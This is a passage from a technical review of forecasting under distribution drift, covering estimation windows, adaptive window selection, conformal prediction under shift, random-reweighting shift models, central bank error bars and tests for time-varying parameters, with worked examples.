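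A backtest on nine industrial economies favoured the robust weights too. Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth from 1994 to 2009 using the slope of the yield curve, which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Weighting the countries by GDP, they compared each method's squared error with that of equal weights on all past data:

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
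|---|---|---|
| Data since the last estimated break | +11% | +8% |
| Optimal weights with estimated breaks | −5% | +5% |
| Robust weights | −10% | −3% |

Only the robust weights reduced the average error at both horizons, and the four-quarter reduction was not statistically significant. For 2001 to 2006, these weights raised the four-quarter error by 32%.

Right after a break, favouring recent data may not help. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, compared several such methods using the US data available when each forecast would have been made, before later revisions. For inflation after the break of the early 1980s, rolling windows, exponential weights and averages over windows produced forecast errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than those from a model that used all the data. For GDP growth after the 2008 crisis, using all the data also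 did well, but the differences were smaller.

Under the formula for a single break, a short window can be less accurate than a long one soon after the break. Two periods after the mean shifts by 5, a window of 20 observations still contains 18 old ones. Its mean squared error is 25.3, compared with 25.0 for all 100 observations, because it has five times the estimation error and removes only about a tenth of the bias. The shorter window becomes useful later, when new data make up a good share of it.

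### Statistical error and drift error

All these rules assume something about the change, such as its speed or the number of breaks. Researchers in machine learning have asked how well a window can work when the forecaster assumes much less. They start from the bound introduced earlier, which is the sum of statistical error and drift error for a window of the latest r observations. The drift error is the distance between today's distribution and the average distribution over the window.

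An estimate of the probabilities of k categories, such as the shares of customers who choose each of k products, has a statistical error of roughly √(k/r) when it uses a window of r periods. If the distribution can move by at most d per period, the drift error is at most about rd. Balancing the two errors gives a window proportional to (k/d²)^(1/3) and an error proportional to (kd)^(1/3). In the worst case, every step goes in the same direction, which is why the best window for a steady trend also involved a cube root.

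Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, proved that no method can beat a well-chosen window by more than a constant factor in the worst case, as long as the limit on drift does not jump abruptly. Elaborate weights can still improve on a window, as the break example showed, but their worst-case advantage does not grow with the amount of data.

They also show how much the choice of window depends on the assumed limit on change. Suppose that a share d of the probability is reshuffled among the categories every period and the rest never changes. The distribution can move by d in one period, but it is never further than d from any past distribution, because the changes do not accumulate. With 10 categories and d = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, a forecaster who knows only the limit per period would use a window of about 46 observations,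 while one who also knows that the changes do not accumulate could use about 100,000. The possible error falls from about 0.46 to about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

### Comparing windows of growing length

In practice nobody supplies d. With one observation per date, it is often impossible to estimate how far the distribution moved from one date to the next. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* gives a way to choose the window without that information:

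1. Start with a window of one observation, r = 1.
2. Make the estimates from the latest r observations and again from the latest 2r, and find the largest difference between the two sets.
3. If the difference is no more than four times S(r), an upper limit on the sampling error, double r and repeat the comparison.
4. If the difference is larger, stop and use the latest r observations. Stop also when there are too few data to double the window again.

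S(r) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r and is set so that, with high probability, the sampling error stays within it at every window length.

The method works because doubling the window lowers the statistical error in the bound by a known amount and raises the drift error by at most the distance between the two windows' average distributions. That distance can be estimated from the data because each average covers many dates, even though the movement between single dates cannot. If the distance is small, the longer window is a safe choice, but if it is large, today's distribution is far from at least one of the last 2r distributions.

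Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the method's error is within a constant factor of the smallest achievable sum of statistical error and drift error, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with the window. Here they measure drift by the largest distance between today's distribution and any other in the window. If the distribution hasn't changed, the method does almost as well as using all the data.

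The guarantee places no limit on the drift, but it requires independent observations, which rules out many economic and climate series unless the forecaster first models the dependence. The sampling error must also shrink at a known rate, with known constants. Finally, the forecaster must be able to compute the largest difference between two windows, which the paper shows is possible for linear regression and for sorting cases into two classes.

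"Within a constant factor" can also be a weak guarantee, because the proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. Suppose σ = 10, the mean rose by 15 sixteen periods ago, and S(r) is one standard error, σ/√r, which is lower than the method would really use. Ignoring noise, the averages of the latest 16 and 32 observations differ by 7.5, which is below the threshold of 10, so the window keeps growing. The averages of the latest 32 and 64 differ by 3.75, again below the threshold, which is now 7.1. With 100 observations, the procedure ends at a window of 64, whose average is 11 too low. An average of the latest 16 would have had a typical error of 2.5. The procedure would stop at 16 only if the shift exceeded 20, or 2σ. A lower threshold would catch smaller shifts, but noise would also stop the procedure more often, and the proof would no longer apply.

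*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes some of the conditions. Its method estimates the statistical error from the data instead of assuming its worst value. If most purchases from an online shop are concentrated in a few products, the sampling error is smaller than the size of the full catalogue suggests. The method no longer requires a known or fixed list of categories, so the shop can add or drop products. It also checks each new window against the shorter ones it has kept as candidates, instead of only the previous one.

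### Prediction intervals that allow for change

A window gives an estimate, but many forecasters also need a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability. Conformal prediction builds such a range from the past errors of any forecasting method. To get a 90% interval from 99 past errors, the forecaster ranks them by size and takes the ninetieth smallest as the distance on either side of the new forecast. The data need not follow a normal distribution, but they must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift violates that condition.

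Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage drift can cost. Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome. They give past error i a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and use the weighted ranking to set the interval. The loss of coverage is then at most

sum of w(i)·D(i) / [1 + sum of w(i)]

D(i) measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if observation i and the new observation swapped places. If the observations are independent, D(i) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of these two observations. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event.

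Suppose this distance grows by 0.001 for each period of age, roughly as it does when the mean of normally distributed data moves by a quarter of a standard deviation over 100 periods. With 100 past errors and equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 10 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval covers the outcome at least 80% of the time. If the weights are multiplied by 0.95 for each period of age, the loss is at most 3.7 points.

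Discounting leaves fewer effective observations, which limits how heavy it can be. A 90% interval needs weights that add up to at least 9, just as it would need at least nine past errors without weights. If the discount factor is below 0.9, the weights can never add up to 9, so the interval becomes infinitely wide.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch of the record, coverage of the standard intervals fell far below the 90% target, while coverage of the weighted ones stayed close to it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the bound holds for data with any joint distribution and that the weighted method keeps its full coverage if nothing has changed. However, a forecaster cannot calculate the bound from the data because the distances D(i) are unknown. The bound therefore shows why discounting helps, but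 not how much coverage a particular interval has.

### Correcting the interval after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval according to its own record. Let α be the target share of misses, such as 0.1, and let α(t) be the level used in period t, so that the interval's width comes from the 1 − α(t) quantile of recent errors. After each outcome the forecaster updates the level:

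α(t+1) = α(t) + γ[α − err(t)]

Here err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss. After ten misses in a row, the level drops from 0.1 to 0.055, and the interval extends to the 94.5th percentile of recent errors instead of the 90th.

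Over a long enough run, the share of misses must approach the target, however the data behave. If the level falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the level has to rise again. A similar limit applies at the top. Because the level stays in a narrow range, hits and misses must nearly balance in the long run. After T periods, the difference between the actual and target share of misses is at most

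[max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ]/(Tγ)

With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, which is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 periods and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger γ lowers the bound but makes the intervals swing more between too wide and too narrow.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, measured by the squared return. Each day they refitted a standard volatility model to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. They plotted coverage averaged over two-year stretches for four stocks, chosen because intervals with a fixed level had clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. The intervals also performed well on the other eight stocks. A two-year average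 could still hide a few bad weeks at the start of a crisis.

The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to any particular forecast. A method could meet a 90% guarantee with useless intervals, infinitely wide nine times out of ten and empty the rest of the time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one, but adds that extensions designed for milder departures from exchangeability no longer apply when shifts are unknown and possibly large. Several groups have since developed the online approach further, including Gibbs and Candès in 2024.

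### Future drift at long horizons

Choosing a window accounts for past drift but does not predict how far the mean will move next. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs between the last observation and the forecast date, and the window-doubling algorithm estimates only today's distribution. In the first worked example, the best window reduces the variance from estimation error and past drift to 11, but future drift over 12 periods adds more than that.

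The speed of drift cannot be worked out from the best window alone, because different kinds of change can have the same best window. If the best window is 17 and σ is 10, the random-walk formula gives q ≈ 1.04, but a steady trend of 0.21 per period would have the same best window. Over the next 12 periods, the two imply similar movements in the mean, typically 3.5 for the random walk and 2.5 for the trend. Over 120 periods, the typical movement is 11 for the random walk and 25 for the trend, so the way the relationship changes determines most of the error bar, even though it hardly mattered for choosing the window.

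Conformal intervals can account for future drift if the forecaster builds them from past errors at the same horizon, because those errors include whatever drift followed each forecast. But twenty years of monthly data provide only 120 such errors for ten-year forecasts, and neighbouring errors cover almost the same ten years. Adaptive correction is also slow at this horizon, since the forecaster has to wait ten years to learn whether an interval missed. With one forecast a year and a step size of γ = 0.005, the guarantee would still place no limit on the share of misses after a century of outcomes.

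## Measuring change from repeated studies and past forecast errors

A single record rarely contains enough long-range outcomes to estimate future drift, so some researchers study changes that have already happened. Psychologists have run the same experiment at dozens of sites, health surveys repeat the same measurements every few years, and central banks can compare decades of their forecasts with what happened. If a forecaster treats each change as a random draw, past changes indicate how large the next one is likely to be, even if their causes are unknown.

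### A randomly reweighted population

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, turned this idea into a statistical model. They distinguish the target population, which the analyst wants to know about, from the population that supplied the data. The error of an estimate then has two parts:

error = [estimate − value in the sampled population] + [value in the sampled population − value in the target population]

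The first bracket is estimation error and the second is the shift. If the target is the same population at a later date, the shift combines past drift and future drift.

To model the shift, divide the target population into M groups of equal probability. Each group receives a random positive weight W, and its share of the sampled population is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. Some kinds of people or events therefore become more common than in the target and others less common, for no systematic reason. The analyst draws n observations from this reweighted population. In large samples, the variance of an average is the usual σ²/n multiplied by

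δ² = 1 + r·Var(W)/E[W]²

Here r = n/M is the number of observations per group, and Var(W) and E[W] are the variance and mean of the weights. The 1 represents sampling noise and the second term represents the shift. This δ is not the discount factor, and W is a weight, not the drift variance of the earlier regression model.

Suppose there are 100 groups and the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a group making up 1% of the target typically makes up between 0.5% and 1.5% of the sampled population. The table uses σ = 10.

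| Observations | Usual standard error | δ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 | 0.16 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 10.0 | 0.50 |

A hundred times as much data reduces the usual standard error by a factor of ten but the typical error by less than a third. The estimate is never more accurate than an average of 400 observations from the target population, however large the sample. The analyst can't detect this limit from the estimate of σ, because the scatter within the sample stays almost the same when the weights change.

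### Disagreement among estimators

The same multiplier applies to every average the analyst can calculate from the data. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that this follows from a symmetry assumption, roughly that random reweighting affects equally probable events similarly. The analyst can therefore measure the multiplier from quantities whose true values are known, such as census figures, or from several estimates of the same quantity.

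Analysts often have several such estimates. For example, they may estimate a treatment's effect using regressions with different sets of control variables. Jeong and Rothenhäusler assume that all of these regressions would give the same result in an unlimited sample from the target population. Any differences must then come from sampling noise or from the shift, and the analyst can calculate how much to expect from sampling noise.

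Suppose four estimators give 2, 3, 5 and 6, each with a usual standard error of 1, and their errors are uncorrelated. Their average is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of estimators, gives a variance of 3.3. Sampling noise alone would give about 1, so the estimate of δ² is 3.3. The usual standard error of the average is 1/√4, or 0.5, and multiplying it by √3.3 gives 0.91.

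The 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9, compared with 3.0 to 5.0 for the usual one. Part of the extra width comes from the multiplier. The rest comes from having only four estimators to measure it with, which is why the interval extends 3.2 standard errors either side of the average instead of 2. A 95% range for δ² would run from 1.07, which is almost no shift, to 46.

Estimators calculated from the same data usually have correlated errors, so the method first converts the estimators into combinations whose errors are uncorrelated. This step becomes unstable when the estimators are nearly identical. A fifth regression that hardly differs from the fourth adds almost no information about the shift.

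In simulations with eight regressions and between 200 and 1,000 observations, the adjusted intervals came much closer to their nominal 95% coverage than the usual ones. With the strongest shift and the largest sample, δ² was about 11, a value at which a usual 95% interval contains the true answer only about 45% of the time. In another simulation, one regression omitted an important control variable, so the estimators no longer agreed even in the target population. The estimated multiplier was too large and the intervals were too wide.

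The disagreement comes from data already collected, so it cannot increase if the population changes afterwards. Measuring how much populations differ requires data from more than one population.

### Effects carried from one site to another

*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The Pipeline project tested ten hypotheses about moral judgement, and Many Labs 1 tested well-known findings such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses. Together they provided 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The sample sizes in an earlier version of the paper (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) average about 225 participants per study in the Pipeline project and 170 in Many Labs 1.

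For each hypothesis, the study used the effect estimated at one site to build a 95% prediction interval for the estimate at another, then checked whether the interval contained the actual result. Doing this for every pair of sites in both directions gave more than 20,000 comparisons, though many share the same data. Intervals that allowed only for sampling noise contained the other site's result less than 95% of the time, even though the laboratories had followed the same procedures as closely as they could.

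A common remedy is to reweight the first site's participants so that they match the second site's in age, gender, education and other recorded characteristics. Reweighting did not restore the coverage, and sometimes reduced it. The effect of the treatment also differed between people with similar recorded characteristics. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in recorded characteristics explained less than a tenth of the variation between sites.

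The recorded characteristics were still useful for judging the size of the hidden shift. The authors measured both in standard deviations. For most pairs of sites, the hidden shift was smaller than the average shift in the characteristics, and it tended to be larger where the characteristics differed more. They therefore centred the interval on the reweighted estimate and extended it in each direction by

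shift in characteristics × standard deviation of the part of the result that the characteristics do not explain

If the characteristics differ by 0.2 standard deviations and the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.3. These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. They were also much shorter than intervals designed for the worst possible shift. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) describes this worst-case approach as often too conservative.

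The random shift model alone implies only that the hidden shift is typically no larger than the visible one, which does not guarantee that coverage. If the two shifts were equally strong and there were many characteristics, the hidden shift would stay within the interval 68% of the time. For 95% coverage, the hidden shift has to be about half the size of the visible one, which was true in these experiments but might not be elsewhere.

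A second version of the method measures the ratio of hidden to visible shift for some hypotheses and applies it to others tested at the same sites, instead of fixing the ratio in advance. Coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as short as if the right ratio had been known from the start. This is the best evidence in the study that the typical size of a change can be learned from other cases.

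Neither project chose its sites to be different, so Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen for their diversity. The simple intervals still covered the results but were much wider than necessary, probably because those researchers had varied the visible characteristics more than anything else. The opposite design would be more dangerous, because if every site recruited people with identical characteristics, the visible shift would be zero however large the hidden one was.

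### Changes measured across years

Forecasters are concerned with change over time rather than differences between sites. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, tested the random shift model on both. They assume that an analyst has trained a prediction model on individual records from one population but has only group averages for the population of interest. The analyst must then decide how far to adjust the model towards those averages, which are noisy.

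Their method compares the averages in the two populations, scaling each difference so that its square would average 1 if there were only sampling noise. Any excess over 1 is evidence of a shift. With s² for the variance the shift adds to an average, as a multiple of the outcome's own variance, the analyst makes a fraction γ of the full adjustment:

γ = (1/n₁ + s²)/(1/n₁ + s² + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of individual records and n₂ is the number of observations behind the averages. The fraction A in the Kalman filter has the same form. With 5,000 records and averages based on 300 observations, γ is 0.06 if there is no shift and 0.76 if the squared differences average 4.

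One test used the US health survey NHANES to predict people's blood lead levels from 16 characteristics. A model was trained on 1,000 people from one survey year, then adjusted using averages by race from a survey at least ten years later. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over 15 pairs of years with 300 trials each.

| Method | Averages from 800 people | Averages from 10 people |
|---|---|---|
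| Old model, no adjustment | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Adjustment assuming no shift | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Adjustment using the estimated shift | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Full adjustment | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Best fraction, chosen with hindsight | 0.074 | 0.078 |

An analyst who assumes no shift gives ten new people about 1% of the weight, so the model hardly changes. With the same ten people, estimating the shift reduced the error by a fifth. Most of this gain came from recognising that the shift was large, since the full adjustment did nearly as well on average. But for several pairs of years, the full adjustment based on ten people did worse than the old model.

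The results were similar for differences between places. Adjusting a model of one shop's sales improved predictions for all nine other shops. Adjusting a model of hospital payments in California improved predictions by 26–39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but hardly at all in Missouri and Indiana.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler also checked whether the differences followed the normal distribution that the random shift model predicts. The differences in the shop data fitted it well, but those across some of the longest gaps in the lead data, such as 1999 to 2017, did not. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest that random changes may have combined with another kind of shift in those cases.

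The method needs some data from the target population, so it can correct for a change only after the change has begun. Someone forecasting ten years ahead has no averages from the target date. They could measure the shifts over earlier ten-year gaps and add the typical size of those shifts to the error bar, assuming the next decade will resemble earlier ones.

### Shifts that share a direction

Random reweighting has no preferred direction, so its effects average out to zero over many shifts. This assumption fails when there is a trend. Since the late 1980s, warming has moved temperatures in central England mostly upward, so an error bar centred on the old average would be in the wrong place even if its width correctly reflected past changes. The random shift model also treats each pair of populations separately and doesn't describe how shifts build up over time, so a forecaster who has measured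 shifts over five years needs another assumption, such as a random walk or a steady trend, to extend them to twenty.

A bias shared by all the estimators is harder to detect because it doesn't change how much they disagree. If the four estimators in the example were all 5 too high, the true value would be about −1, but the interval would still run from 1.1 to 6.9. The investment models on Hendry's Treasury panel, which all failed at once, had this problem. Jeong and Rothenhäusler recommend choosing estimators that are vulnerable to different biases. This helps with flaws in particular methods but not with a location shift that affects them all.

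### Error bars from past forecasts

A record of past forecasts does include shared failures, because it compares the forecasts with what happened. Several central banks set the width of their error bars from past errors at the same forecast horizon, as in conformal prediction.

*Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, compared this approach with intervals from a statistical model of the economy. The two were broadly similar, but the model gave narrower ranges for unemployment and economic growth and a wider one for consumer prices. The paper attributes these differences to the information each approach used. The researchers fitted the model to data that already showed unemployment trending down, which forecasters at the time had not known would happen. But the model included no advance information about a new sales tax that raised prices.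 Hindsight about trends such as the fall in unemployment makes drift look more predictable than it was, and using a record of real forecasts avoids this problem.

Each past error contains outcome noise, estimation error, past drift, future drift and any mistakes of judgement. In the first worked example, a long record of forecasts made twelve periods ahead would have a typical error of about 12.1, which is the right width for the error bar. The forecaster could find that width without estimating q or even knowing that the mean was moving.

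But the record would not show that drift accounts for 45 of the total variance of 146, so the forecaster could not tell whether a shorter window would help or how quickly the error bar should widen beyond the longest horizon on record. The error bar would also be much too wide for the underlying mean, which has a typical error of 6.8. Farmer and Lafond's pooled errors for technology costs have the same limitation.

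The Federal Reserve began publishing error bars of this kind in November 2007, drawing on work by Reifschneider and Tulip. Its policymakers' central projection for unemployment at the end of 2010 was 4.8%, and the typical error over the previous twenty years had been 1.1 percentage points. Unemployment was actually 9.6%, a miss of 4.4 times the typical error. *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* calculates that, if errors were normally distributed with constant variance, a miss this large should happen once in 80,000 forecasts. It concludes that the variance had changed or, more plausibly, that the errors were not normally distributed.

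Sampling noise in the error bar explains part of the surprise. Twenty years contain only about seven separate three-year periods. If the forecaster estimated the spread from seven independent errors, the probability of a miss this large is about 1 in 300. That is still rare, but more than 200 times as likely as in the original calculation.

The width of the intervals also depends on which period the past errors come from. The Australian estimates left out the recession of the early 1990s, and including it would have widened the intervals. Adding the volatile 1970s and 1980s would probably have widened them further. Economic conditions in many rich countries became much steadier in the early 1980s, then less predictable in some of them around the financial crisis. Choosing how many past errors to use is therefore another window problem, this time for estimating the size of the errors instead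 of the mean. The Bank of England adjusts its historical averages by judgement, while the Federal Reserve publishes the averages with a statement about whether uncertainty is higher or lower than usual.

### How long a fitted pattern lasts

Past errors can also help a forecaster decide when to stop extrapolating. Żebrowski, Jonas and Jarnicka (2017), in *Towards Handling Uncertainty in Prognostic Scenarios*, developed a procedure for this at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, or IIASA, near Vienna. They call the period over which a pattern remains credible its "explainable outreach". In its simplest form, the procedure works as follows:

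1. Fit a pattern, such as a straight line, to the early part of the record.
2. Extend the line and its prediction band over the later part.
3. Count how many periods pass before an observation falls outside the band. This is the outreach from that starting date.
4. Add one observation to the early part and repeat, until the record ends.

The result is a series of outreaches from different dates. If they are similar in length and width, the forecaster can expect the latest pattern to last about as long. This expectation is an extrapolation, because no later data exist to test it. It assumes that the system will not change much faster than it did in the past, which is a weaker assumption than that it never changes.

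Even if the pattern never changes, each new observation has a 5% chance of falling outside a 95% band, so noise alone would end about half of all outreaches within 14 observations. Żebrowski and colleagues therefore relax the rule when they use regression, ending the outreach only when the later observations would be very unlikely if the fitted pattern still held.

A long outreach can also be misleading, because a very wide band contains almost any observation. The score for each outreach is therefore its length divided by the width of the band at its end. Near the end of the record, observations may stay inside the band only because too few remain to contradict the pattern.

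In tests on artificial data with straight, curved and periodic trends, the straight line was the most reliable choice. Żebrowski and colleagues then applied it to global carbon dioxide emissions and atmospheric carbon dioxide concentrations. Both series look smooth over several decades, but the researchers found that a linear trend remained credible for a "rather short" period.

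## Can drift be told apart from noise?

The worked examples used an assumed value for the drift variance, q. With a real record, the forecaster has to estimate q, and a short record contains very little information about it.

### The chance of detecting drift

The simplest check compares the average of the first half of the record with the average of the second half. In the running example, σ = 10 and q = 1, and the best window for estimating today's mean has 17 observations. Sampling noise alone gives the difference between averages of eight and nine observations a standard error of 10 × √(1/8 + 1/9), or 4.9. A test at the 5% level rejects a constant mean when the difference is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or 9.5.

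The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 13.6. Drift in the example typically separates the two averages by only 2.4, so the test rejects a constant mean about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if the mean never moved.

A longer record raises the power to detect drift, but the error that drift causes grows faster. Suppose the forecaster uses the full-record average to estimate today's mean. The second column of the table gives the true error variance of that estimate divided by σ²/m, the variance the forecaster would quote.

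| Observations | True variance ÷ quoted variance | Chance of rejecting constancy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.9 | 8% |
| 40 | 6.1 | 20% |
| 70 | 17 | 38% |
| 100 | 34 | 52% |
| 140 | 66 | 64% |

With 100 observations, the test misses the drift about half the time, even though the true error variance is 34 times the quoted one.

Failing to reject a constant mean is therefore weak evidence that the mean is constant. With 100 observations, the test fails to reject 95% of the time if the mean is fixed and 48% of the time if q is 1, so the result favours a fixed mean by only two to one. A forecaster who started with even odds would still put the chance of drift at one in three. On those odds, the average of the latest 34 observations has an expected squared error of 6.5, compared with 7.1 for all 100 and 7.6 for the latest 17, so failing to detect change does not justify using all the data. If the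 mean is drifting but the test does not detect it, the average of all 100 typically misses today's mean by 4.4, compared with 3.3 for the latest 17.

More powerful tests exist, but they face the same limit. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, measured the amount of drift in a record of T observations by

λ = T√q/σ

which is 10 for 100 observations in the example. The tests they studied had a power of about 25% at λ = 4, 50% at λ = 7 and more than 80% at λ = 14. The best window for a drifting mean is √3·σ/√q observations long, so its λ is always √3, or 1.7, whatever the noise and the drift. Reaching 80% power takes a record about eight times as long as the window the forecaster would want to average.

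### What the tests compare

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 extends the comparison of two halves to regressions. The forecaster picks a date, fits one regression to the whole record and a separate regression to each side of the date, and compares the sums of squared residuals, S:

F = (S for the whole record − S before − S after)/(k·s²)

Here k is the number of coefficients and s² is the residual variance of the two separate fits. F averages about 1 if the coefficients are constant. When the only coefficient is a mean, F is the square of the ratio between the difference in the two averages and the standard error of that difference.

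The usual threshold for F is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who doesn't know the date can calculate F at every possible date and take the largest, as Richard Quandt proposed, but must then use a higher threshold. In Stock and Watson's simulations with a constant mean, the largest F was above 3.2 half the time. F at a single date fixed in advance is above 3.2 only about 7% of the time.

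Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) compared each observation with a forecast made only from earlier observations, and kept a running total of the errors. If the coefficients are constant, the total wanders around zero. After a change, the errors tend to share a sign, so the total moves steadily away from zero.

Jukka Nyblom's test of 1989 looks for coefficients that follow a random walk. It fits constant coefficients to the whole record and examines the running totals of the residuals. For a mean, with R(t) as the sum of the first t residuals, the statistic is

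L = [R(1)² + R(2)² + … + R(T)²]/(T²σ²)

If the mean has wandered, residuals of the same sign cluster together and the totals become large.

For each number of breaks, Bai and Perron's (1998) method finds the dates that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. It accepts another break only if the fit improves by more than chance would explain.

Rejecting constant coefficients does not show what kind of change took place. Stock and Watson found that when drift is small, tests built for a single break have almost the same power as Nyblom's test, which was built for continuous movement. False alarms also make the estimated coefficients less accurate. *Bayesian Analysis of Coefficient Instability in Dynamic Regressions* reports simulations in which the coefficients never changed. With 100 observations and one lag of each variable, estimating breaks by Bai and Perron's method and keeping only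 the data after the last one more than doubled the squared error of the estimated coefficients. With three lags, it raised the error by 5% to 22%.

Economists have assumed constant coefficients because a test failed to reject them. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) recounts that Bernanke and Mihov considered letting coefficients change over time in their 1998 study of monetary policy, but kept them constant after Bruce Hansen's test found no instability. Cogley and Sargent later showed that the test had low power.

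### Estimates of exactly zero

The forecaster can estimate q instead of testing whether it is zero. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the observed data most probable. When drift is small, the estimate is often exactly zero.

The comparison of two halves shows why. With 100 observations and σ = 10, the squared difference between the two averages has an expected value of 4 + 33.3q, where the 4 comes from noise. If the observed difference is d, the value of q that fits it best is

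(d² − 4)/33.3

This is negative whenever the averages are less than 2 apart. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate becomes zero. When the true q is 1, this happens 26% of the time with 100 observations and 63% of the time with 17. Full maximum likelihood uses more of the data but has the same problem. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide to reproducing the calculations, notes that the likelihood can peak at a negative value.

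Stock and Watson calculated how often different methods return zero. The table's first version of maximum likelihood fits the starting level of the mean as an unknown constant, and the second averages over possible starting levels.

| λ | Maximum likelihood, level fitted | Maximum likelihood, level averaged | Median-unbiased, largest F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 57% | 43% |
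| 4 | 72% | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |

A forecaster who accepts an estimate of zero for q will use the constant model's error bars, which leave out the uncertainty about q.

The last column shows Stock and Watson's alternative. They simulated the distribution of a test statistic, such as the largest F, for many values of λ and recorded each median. The forecaster calculates the statistic from the real data and finds the λ whose median matches it. For example, if the largest F is 5.0, the estimate of λ is about 4.2, because the median is 4.8 when λ is 4 and 5.7 when λ is 5. With 100 observations and σ = 10, the mean then typically moves by 0.42 per period. If the statistic is below its median for λ = 0, the estimate is zero.

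In large samples, this estimate is too high about as often as it is too low, so it is called median-unbiased. The estimate from the first version of maximum likelihood is too low 77% of the time at λ = 5. Correcting this bias means that the new estimator sometimes gives values that are far too high. It is about as efficient as the better version of maximum likelihood up to λ = 6, but at λ = 10 maximum likelihood needs only about three quarters as many observations for the same accuracy.

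### Trend growth in the United States

Stock and Watson applied the method to the growth of US output per person from 1947 to 1995. In their model, quarterly growth at an annual rate is a slowly wandering trend plus autocorrelated noise. None of their six tests rejected a constant trend, even at the 10% level. The first version of maximum likelihood put the drift at zero, which implies trend growth of 1.8% throughout.

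The median-unbiased estimates of the typical movement in trend growth ranged from zero to 0.13 percentage points per quarter, depending on the test statistic. Under the highest estimate, trend growth fell from 2.25% in the 1950s to 1.36% in the early 1990s. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate ran from zero to 0.62 points per quarter.

A long forecast depends heavily on where in that interval the true value lies. Over ten years, a random walk with steps of 0.13 points typically moves by 0.8 points, and one with steps of 0.62 moves by 3.9. Even with almost fifty years of quarterly data, the error from future drift in the trend could therefore be anywhere from zero to twice the average growth rate.

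### Priors on the drift variance

Bayesian forecasters start with a prior, a probability distribution for q that represents what they believe before seeing the data. They update it with the data and average the forecast over the plausible values of q, rather than using a single estimate. When the record is short, the result mostly reflects the prior. In the example with 17 observations, even a difference of two standard errors between the halves would multiply the odds of q = 1 relative to no drift by only 1.3.

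Larger models have the same weakness. Many studies of monetary policy use a set of regressions with drifting coefficients, in which one number, κ, sets the typical step size under the prior. Multiplying κ by ten multiplies the prior expected drift variance by a hundred. In a 2005 study of American data, Giorgio Primiceri chose κ = 0.01 for the regression coefficients, and others have since copied that value. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) calls the choice important but keeps his settings for comparability.

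In *Choosing Prior Hyperparameters*, Amir-Ahmadi, Matthes and Wang (2018) estimated κ along with the rest of the model. For Britain and the euro area, they found that all the coefficients except the intercepts drifted less than Primiceri's value implies. The estimated coefficients and the long-run forecasts both moved more smoothly. Under Primiceri's value, the long-run forecasts had swung too much to be easily read as trends.

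They then forecast the euro-area economy up to four quarters ahead, using a single κ for all the regression coefficients. Each figure in the table is the typical error divided by the error with κ = 0.01, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Forecast | κ estimated | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.86 | 9.42 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.71 | 1.61 |
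| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Interest rate, one quarter ahead | 1.23 | 1.82 |
| Interest rate, four quarters ahead | 1.14 | 1.60 |

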